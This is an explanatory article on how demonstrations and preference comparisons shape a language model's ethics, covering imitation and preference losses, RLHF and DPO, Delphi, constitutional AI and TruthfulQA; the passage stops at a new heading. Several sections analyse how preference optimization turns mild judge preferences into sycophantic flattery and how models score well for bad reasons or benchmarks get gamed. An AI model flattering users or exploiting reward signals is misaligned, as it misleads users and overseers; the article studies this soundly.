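# Demonstrations and preference comparisons as sources of a language model's ethics

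## Two kinds of human evidence and where they enter training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products that run on such models. People ask them for moral advice, and the answers express positions on what is right. Most of these positions come from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The part of the data from which a model learns how to act or judge is its *moral signal*.

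Most of that signal comes from two kinds of human evidence. A *demonstration* is text that developers train the model to reproduce, whether they found it on the web or had somebody write it as an example. A *preference comparison* is a record that a judge preferred one answer over another to the same prompt, which is the text a user gives the model. It is only roughly true that demonstrations show what people do while comparisons show what people judge right, and the reason depends on where each kind of evidence enters training.

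### Prediction of a large text corpus

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model until it predicts each next fragment (a *token*) well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual scale in the trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Developers filter this text before using it, removing menus and duplicates. They also try to remove hate speech, with mixed results, because automatic filters can throw out legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English.

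*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a current example in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code along with the model. The smaller version, with 7 billion adjustable parameters, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage. A shorter stage called midtraining added about 100 billion more tokens, with extra weight on mathematics, science and code. The result is a *base model*, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training, and researchers compare them to find out when a behavior appeared.

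Suppose a user writes, "I read my partner's messages while they were asleep. Was that wrong?" A web-scale corpus contains many similar texts, including forum confessions, replies that call the writer a snoop or tell them to leave, advice columns, and novels in which a jealous husband opens letters. A base model continues the user's text the way such texts tend to continue. The continuation might be a verdict, but it might equally be three more sentences of confession or a quarrel between two imaginary commenters, because nothing in pretraining has given the model the role of answering.

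### Demonstrations written as answers

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) gives the model the role of an assistant. Developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with selected example answers, and it learns to imitate those answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described fine-tuning as the part of training that turns a predictive text model into an assistant.

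The pattern that most later work follows comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them write answers to prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors made up. The resulting set covered about 13,000 prompts. For each one the contractor had to work out what the user wanted and also to mind things the user had not asked for, such as truthfulness and the avoidance of harmful content. For the question about the messages, an invented but typical demonstration would be:

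> Yes, I think it was. Your worry explains why you did it, but it doesn't change the fact that your partner hadn't agreed to it. If something has been making you doubt them, it would be better to say so openly, and that conversation will probably have to include what you did.

Training on this example makes the whole answer more likely, word by word. The model learns the verdict, the gentle tone, the length, and the habits of offering a next step and of answering at all, with no label to show which of these features mattered.

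### Comparisons, reward models and preference optimization

Next come the comparisons. Developers have the fine-tuned model produce several answers to one prompt, and an *annotator*, who is a person or a model standing in for one, says which is better. Take two more invented answers to the same question:

- Answer A: "Yes. It was a breach of their trust, even if you found nothing. I'd tell them."
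- Answer B: "Don't be hard on yourself. You had a feeling something was off, and anyone in your place would have looked."

If the annotator picks A, the record contains the prompt, the two answers and a mark that A won, but not the reason. The annotator may have thought A was more honest, or may just have liked that it was short. B is an example of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the model should correct or disagree with them. An annotator who finds B kinder can mark it the winner.

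A and B also differ on whether snooping is acceptable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use the term *value gap* for the difference in expressed values between the preferred and rejected answers in a comparison dataset. This pair has a wide gap. If both answers had called the act wrong and differed only in layout, the gap would have been close to zero, and the pair would have held little information about privacy between partners, however carefully the annotator chose.

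In the InstructGPT project, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six, so 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Before ranking, the annotator scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked, among other things, whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment. Developers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which learns from preference comparisons to give any answer a numerical score, including answers no annotator has seen. A new answer should score high if it resembles answers that annotators mostly preferred.

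*Preference optimization* is the training that then makes preferred answers more likely. It comes in two main forms:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) goes through the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in InstructGPT's case one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model toward answers that score higher.
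- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model on the recorded pairs themselves, so that each preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Both forms usually include a constraint that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. *Optimization pressure* is how far training may move the model from that point to increase reward. It matters because a reward model only estimates what annotators like, and a model under heavy pressure can learn to produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

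These steps had a large effect relative to the human work they required. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The annotators ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, the model trained on demonstrations, and the model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons.

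Many current recipes add one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then this stage. A question about a partner's messages has no such checker, so the direct evidence on moral questions still comes from demonstrations and comparisons.

### Where "what people do" and "what people judge right" come apart

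The simple pairing is partly right. Much of the text in a corpus records conduct without comment, and a comparison always involves some evaluation. But each stage also supplies the kind of evidence that the pairing assigns to the other.

The corpus contains many judgments, including advice columns, sermons, court rulings, film reviews and replies to people who describe what they did. A model that learns to predict these texts learns what people condemn as well as what they do. In the example of the messages, the corpus may well contain more condemnation of snooping than plain description of it, because people who snoop without regret have little reason to post about it.

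Fine-tuning demonstrations are even further from ordinary conduct. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by asking candidates to answer a few sensitive prompts. Researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. Such an answer is evidence of what a capable person writes when told to answer well and graded on the result. A contractor who reads a partner's messages every evening could easily write the demonstration quoted above.

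Comparisons are choices that people make under instructions. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Those two orders could easily produce different winners for the same pair of answers, even if nobody's moral opinions changed. OpenAI told annotators to decide borderline cases in the evaluations by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". That is a sensible question about a commercial product, but it differs from asking which answer is morally right. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

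The same contractors wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, so the two kinds of evidence reliably differ only in what they record. A demonstration is a complete text for the model to copy, while a comparison records only that a contractor preferred one text to another.

### Delphi: moral verdicts learned by imitation

The clearest counterexample to the simple pairing is Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral verdict. It labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on a collection of 1,670,620 items that they named the Commonsense Norm Bank (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

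Most of the Norm Bank comes from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, which draws its situations from two Reddit forums (one where users ask whether they behaved badly), the *Dear Abby* advice column and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, each pairing an action, such as "running the blender at 5am", with a judgment, such as "it's rude". In this format, the running example would become the action "reading your partner's messages", paired with a judgment such as "it's wrong". Other items come from stories in which crowdworkers wrote a moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal, and from a dataset of offensive social media posts. The researchers turned rules of thumb into about 478,000 statements to accept or reject, and produced many of the statements to reject by flipping the judgment semi-automatically.

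Delphi started from a language model with 11 billion parameters and learned by imitation to reproduce the verdict that went with each description. In the terms used above, every item is a demonstration, though nearly all of the content is judgment. The Norm Bank also includes 28,296 items that compare two situations and record which is morally more acceptable. Delphi learned these the same way, by reproducing the recorded label. They are not preference comparisons, because nobody chose between two answers to a prompt.

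Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of items held back from training. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 on the same test, with neither model shown examples first. Delphi's lead is unsurprising, since it had trained on this type of data. The 92.8% figure measures agreement with a particular group of annotators, so a model could reach it by reproducing their mistakes.

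The Delphi researchers called their aim descriptive, meaning that the system should predict what people judge without claiming what they ought to do. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for shared moral principles by collecting many people's verdicts on particular cases. They also argued that scientists should not choose general moral principles themselves, because there is no consensus on them. Rawls later held that theory must also correct widely shared verdicts when these are unjust, and the researchers accept that Delphi covers only the first half of that method.

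A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), questioned whether Delphi's data described morality at all. The examples include "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. The critics also doubted that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by arguing that recent moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This defense works better for the coffee example than for the soy milk one, where only the drinker is at risk and no convention is involved.

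Labeling the website's answers as descriptive also worked poorly in public. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website judged that spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents is okay and that spending $15 billion is wasteful, and visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts. The institute added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept terms before asking anything. A sentence like "it's okay" reads as a ruling regardless of intent, and so does an assistant's reply about a partner's messages.

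### Evidence at second hand

The demonstrations and comparisons described so far come from people, but in current practice models produce much of both. One widely used method is constitutional AI, which TDWI (2026) describes in two phases. In the first, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a list of written principles and revises it, and the revised answers become demonstrations. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair fits the principles better. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude writes responses in line with Anthropic's written statement of values and ranks possible responses, and that these responses and rankings can be used to train later models.

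Olmo 3 was trained on far more demonstrations than preference comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused its recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where people wrote the questions and a model wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a larger count of pairs for Olmo 3, about 260,000. A heuristic rule produced 125,000 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers for another 125,000 from the output of 23 models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations, also synthetic, so a typical pair does not record a person's choice between two answers.

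Comparisons made by a model still depend on people indirectly. People wrote the text the judging model learned from, wrote the principles it applies, and chose it as the judge. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because Claude was trained on human text. When GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, prefers the answer that calls reading a partner's messages a breach of trust, its choice derives from human demonstrations and comparisons in its own training, in proportions OpenAI has not published.

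## What each training objective takes from the data

Training on demonstrations or comparisons minimizes a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model fits its data. The loss for demonstrations depends on how often people write something, and the loss for comparisons depends on how often judges prefer it. These two frequencies can differ widely on the same moral question. If a vice is common in people's writing but judges usually reject it, training on demonstrations teaches the model to reproduce it, while training on comparisons teaches the model to avoid it.

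### Imitation reproduces frequencies

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share one loss, known as cross-entropy. Let $x$ stand for the text so far, $y$ for what comes next, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training texts. It is low when the model gives a high probability to what people actually wrote.

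Take a situation in which somebody has told a convenient lie. Suppose that in 40% of the texts about it the writer condones the lie, and in the other 60% the writer stands up for honesty. If the model gives probability $p$ to condoning, its average loss is

$$-0.4\log p - 0.6\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.4$, where the loss is about 0.67. A model that condoned the lie only 10% of the time would have a loss of 0.98, and one that never condoned it would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to 40% of the data. The loss therefore penalizes a model for being more honest than the writers, just as it does for being less honest.

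The result holds for any number of writers and possible texts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence* that a model with unlimited data and a perfect fit is exactly the average of the people who produced the data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. The same mathematics applies to a vice that half of all people have.

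The 40% applies to a particular context. A base model will condone the lie less often when it continues a sermon than when it continues a boast on a forum. Fine-tuning then applies the same loss to different texts, so if 95% of the selected example answers endorse honesty, a model that fits them perfectly will endorse it 95% of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a special case of training on rewards, in which every example gets a reward of +1.

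Real models only approximate all this. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they argue that the loss should leave base models *calibrated*, so that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. The fit is worse for long outputs. During training a model predicts one token at a time after human text, but in use it continues its own text and small errors accumulate. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the uncertainty at each step tends to grow as the output gets longer. Models may also favor whatever is already common. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, show mathematically that the attention mechanism in current models can magnify small differences in frequency. They analyzed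 systems that recommend products, so it is unclear how far this applies to moral language.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Let $d$ be the score of one answer minus the score of its rival. The probability that a judge prefers the first answer is then

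$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that judges choose the first answer are $e^d$. If 90% of judges prefer the honest answer, the odds are 9 to 1 and the scores differ by about 2.20. If 60% prefer it, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41.

Developers fit the scores by minimizing

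$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this amounts to bringing the predicted preference probabilities as close as possible to the actual ones, for the pairs that judges compared. So a well-fitted reward model also reproduces frequencies. If 60% of judges prefer flattery, it predicts 60%, and any exaggeration has to come from a later step.

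The Bradley–Terry model scores all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If judges on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found more of these cycles than sampling noise would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Training on such data produces the single scale that fits the choices most closely.

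### The tilt toward high reward

Preference optimization then raises the expected reward while charging a price for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. A larger β increases the optimization pressure by weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention, dividing the KL term by β. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the term by β, so a large β in their paper means weak pressure. *From Approximation to Emergence*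 (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put this expression back into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is best at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Training algorithms such as PPO approximate this solution with varying success.

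Direct preference optimization follows from it in one step. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

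Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. In the ideal case, DPO and RLHF produce the same model, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

### How the tilt changes honesty and flattery

When there are only two possible answers, the solution sets the new odds equal to the starting odds multiplied by the judges' odds raised to the power β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) work through this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

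In the earlier example, 40% of texts condone a lie. A model trained to imitate them is honest 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If judges prefer an honest answer to a condoning one 90% of the time, their odds are 9 to 1. At β = 1, preference optimization multiplies the two odds, giving 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, so the model is honest about 93% of the time. Preference optimization makes use of the fact that people write excuses for lies more often than they choose them in a comparison.

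Suppose a user has written a mediocre poem. The model starts out equally likely to flatter the user and to give a candid opinion, and judges prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. At β = 1 the odds of flattery are 1 × 1.5, so the model flatters in 60% of its answers, the same rate at which the judges prefer it. At β = 5 the odds are $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model flatters in 88% of its answers. The increase comes entirely from the greater pressure, because the judges' preferences are the same in both cases.

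| Answer | Share at the start | Judges who prefer it | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about the lie | 60% | 90% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Flattering about the poem | 50% | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| Honest about the lie, but rare at the start | 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.8% |

The step that nearly removes the excuses for lying also turns a mild preference for flattery into a habit, because it multiplies the odds of the answer most judges prefer, whether that preference is a virtue or a weakness. Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition for when sycophancy grows in this way. The starting model also matters. As the last row of the table shows, an answer that nine in ten judges prefer can remain uncommon at low pressure because the starting model hardly ever produced it.

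Xiao and colleagues show that if 51% of judges prefer one answer, a model trained to maximize reward with no penalty would give that answer every time. They call this *preference collapse*. With the penalty, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer would need a β of about 100 to give the preferred one 98% of the time. Selection after training can produce a similar imbalance faster. In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If half of the model's answers are flattering and flattery scores even slightly higher, the best of five will be flattering 97% of the time, because only the order of the scores matters.

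This exaggeration comes from the objective, and developers could choose another one. Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty under which the best solution matches the judges' preferences, whatever the starting model. In the examples above, the model would choose flattery 60% of the time in one and honesty 90% of the time in the other. That seems right for matters of taste, where the minority is not mistaken, but less attractive for the lie, since one answer in ten would still excuse it. The method also had to be modified before it worked. Its pure form reduced one small model's output to near gibberish, because the reward model assigned some reward to meaningless strings of words.

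### What the two formats leave out

A demonstration contains no mark on what to avoid. The imitation loss has a term for the text that somebody wrote and none for the texts they rejected, which lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. One might hope that a written warning would fill the gap. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on insecure program code. In one condition the code appeared without comment, and in another it came with labels such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked each model for new programs and counted how many were insecure:

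- no fine-tuning: 16.7%
- insecure code without comment: 83.3%
- insecure code with warnings: 76.7%
- descriptions of the flaws, with no code: 33.3%
- only secure code: 10.0%

Every output of the model trained on warnings also included the warning label. The loss requires this because the warning and the bad code appeared together in the data. These rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test programs per condition, too few to show that warnings have no effect at all. The experiment also covered only code and small models. Still, the gap between 77% and 17% is large. If the result carries over, a story in which a character lies and the narrator condemns it would teach a model both the lie and the condemnation.

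A training objective can extract more from a demonstration by assuming something about the person who gave it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) notes that if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, each demonstration implies that every alternative was no better, so one example serves as a comparison with everything else the person could have done. The imitation loss does not assume this, and the assumption would be a bad one for most of a web corpus, since someone who posts an angry reply, for example, has not considered all the other possible replies.

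Comparisons mark what to avoid, and this seems to matter most when the bad answer is tempting. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers are much more effective in training than other wrong answers, and that models trained with negative examples get much better at telling correct answers from plausible mistakes. But a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. If 60% of choices go to the flattering answer, every judge might slightly prefer flattery, or a fifth of the judges might always choose it while the rest skim both answers and pick at random. Xing shows that choices alone cannot in general separate what judges value from how closely they looked and what they pick by default. A weak preference may only mean that the answers were hard to evaluate.

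The data also lack the strength of each preference, because a binary choice conveys only a direction (*ResponseRank*, 2025). The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how consistently judges agree, which is different from how much the matter is worth. If 90% of judges prefer honesty to a lie, and 90% prefer short paragraphs to long ones, the model assigns both preferences a reward difference of 2.20.

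Comparisons also don't set an absolute standard. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. Suppose two answers to the question about reading a partner's messages both excuse the snooping, one rudely and one gracefully. The annotator picks the graceful one, and training makes graceful excuses more likely relative to rude ones. Training on comparisons still makes sense because, as *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) points out, people can often choose the better of two answers more easily and reliably than they can give calibrated scores.

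Finally, judges can rank only the answers they are shown. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that a demonstration lets a person make any choice, while a comparison offers only two. An annotator who thinks both replies about the messages miss the point cannot record the better reply they have in mind. The reward model still scores replies that no judge has seen, but those scores are extrapolations. The language model has a similar limit, because an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated for answers that the reference model rarely gives.

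A single comparison holds at most one bit of information, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes. Even a full ranking of nine answers, as in the InstructGPT project, holds no more than about 18.5 bits. A demonstration can hold much more because it picks out one text from a vast number of possible ones. In small simulations with a known reward, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that demonstrations were more useful at first, when little was known, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate. Language model developers also use demonstrations first and comparisons second, but the simulated rewards depended on just three color values, and moral judgment is presumably harder to pin down.

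### An early test of what the rejected answer adds

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) measured how much a model gains from seeing the worse answer as well as the better one. They used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and datasets arranged as pairs of a better and a worse text. One copy of each model learned to imitate the better texts. Another copy, a preference model, learned from both texts to score the better one higher. The researchers then tested how well each copy could pick out the better text among new texts. They took the imitator's pick to be the text with the higher average log-probability per token.

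Preference models did much better on tasks where answers vary in degree of quality, including choosing between summaries and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person involved. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with only right and wrong answers, including program code and four sets of moral questions on commonsense morality, justice, duty and virtue.

Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model trained by imitation on graded examples must either learn from only the best ones or copy many mediocre ones. This problem doesn't arise with right and wrong answers. If the only possible labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a model that learns to produce one also learns to avoid the other. This probably helps explain why Delphi could learn moral verdicts so well by imitation alone. An open-ended reply to somebody who has read their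 partner's messages is more like the summaries, because it can be better or worse in many ways.

The experiment is a limited guide to current assistants. It measured whether models recognize a better text, which is a different skill from writing one. In some of the code tests, the preference models' top choice was less likely to be correct when they had more candidate programs to choose from. The rankings they learned also did not always carry over to new tasks. When the researchers first trained the models on votes and edits from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, good-or-bad labels prepared them better than rankings did. The researchers suspected that a model must partly unlearn one community's ranking before it can learn another's.

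### When an imitator does better than its average teacher

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator never does better than the best of its teachers if it samples from its learned probabilities and all teachers contribute equally to every kind of case. Its expected quality is then the average of theirs.

However, developers can change how strongly the model favors likely words when it samples, using a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1 the model uses its learned probabilities as they are, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely word. The usual method raises the odds between two words to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. If a single word decides whether the model excuses the lie, a temperature of 0.2 raises the odds for honesty from 1.5 to $1.5^5$, which increases the probability of honesty from 60% to 88%. The calculation is the same as in the flattery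 example at β = 5, with a majority of writers in place of a majority of judges.

A majority vote helps when the teachers make different mistakes. Suppose 101 teachers each judge 60% of moral cases correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right in about 98% of cases, because most of the teachers will rarely be wrong about the same case. If the same 40% of cases mislead all of them, the majority will be right in only 60% of cases, and adding more teachers won't help.

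Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that the stronger group's moves varied less. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions in which a low temperature avoided a blunder.

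In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of people and places and designed 100 simulated experts to make independent errors about it. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

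Abreu and colleagues warn that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so the vote can fail. They also describe how a model can outperform the people it imitates when they write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do about law, because it learns each subject from those who understand it best. Neither method looks dependable for ethics. People from one culture tend to excuse the same lies, and those who write most about right and wrong are not obviously the best judges of it. If most of the writers share a prejudice, a low temperature will make the model express it more consistently than they do.

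## What models learn from imitating human text at large

The calculations so far treated a corpus as a set of votes on a single question, such as whether to condone a lie, but real text is more mixed. Suppose somebody posts on a forum, "I know it's wrong, but I read my partner's messages last night. Everyone does it, right?" The writer describes an act, professes a norm against it, and makes a factual claim that is probably false. Posting the message is also an act, because the writer is asking strangers for reassurance. A model that predicts such posts well has to learn something about all of these.

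### What a corpus contains

News stories, memoirs and novels describe conduct and its consequences. They rarely mention the many evenings when nobody reads someone else's private messages, so how often an act appears in a corpus is a poor guide to how often people do it.

People quarrel, sell, apologize and negotiate in writing. A forum post can insult someone, whereas a news story would only report the insult. Imitation comes closest to conduct when a model imitates text that is itself an act, because a model that accurately continues a quarrel will often produce the next insult.

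Sermons, codes of conduct and advice columns state moral norms. People often fall short of the standards they profess, so a corpus can contain both a person's condemnation of lying and that same person's lies.

Finally, people repeat false claims because they have heard them often. Some are moral excuses, such as "everyone does it," and others are about health, such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Researchers can check health claims against evidence far more easily than they can check excuses, so factual errors provided an early test of what models learn by imitating people.

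### TruthfulQA and the falsehoods people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. They defined an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high likelihood in the model's training text. Fitting that text better should make imitative falsehoods more common, whereas it should reduce errors such as getting a multiplication wrong.

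The best model was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a human participant who could look things up online. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Changing the prompt significantly affected GPT-3's truthfulness but not the share of its answers that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems mainly to have made the model give more noncommittal answers.

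Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Small models scored better partly because they gave uninformative answers, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a model could not avoid the question.

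There was an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers had tried many of their questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437 questions selected for that model's weaknesses. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. Three checks suggested that the selection did not explain the trend:

- GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although the researchers had not used it to select questions.
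- When they changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

The questions were still deliberately difficult, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 misled people in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues also suggested, but did not test, that models learn prejudiced language in the same way, because an offensive sentence can be more probable in the training text than an inoffensive one.

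The trend with size did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, January 2025) introduced a revised version of the benchmark. Evans and colleagues reported that by then even base models tended to do better as they grew, although they were unsure whether this held for free-form answers. Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which they took as evidence that *post-training*, meaning all training after the base model, makes models more truthful. They did not explain why the trend in base models had changed. Models that predict text better may have learned that a correction usually follows a question about a well-known myth. The benchmark has also spread across the web, where *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) detected 47% of its items, word for word or nearly so.

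Clues in the answer options can also inflate the multiple-choice scores. In the old version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could rule them out. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without the question. The revised version offers one true and one false answer, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still picked out the true one with 68.9% accuracy from six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, again without the question. Negation helped most, probably because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. They released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which these features barely help.

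TruthfulQA still shows that models can learn common errors by imitating human text, and that in 2021 a model that imitated such text better could be less truthful. It is weak evidence about how truthful a current model is.

### Predicting people in bargaining and other games

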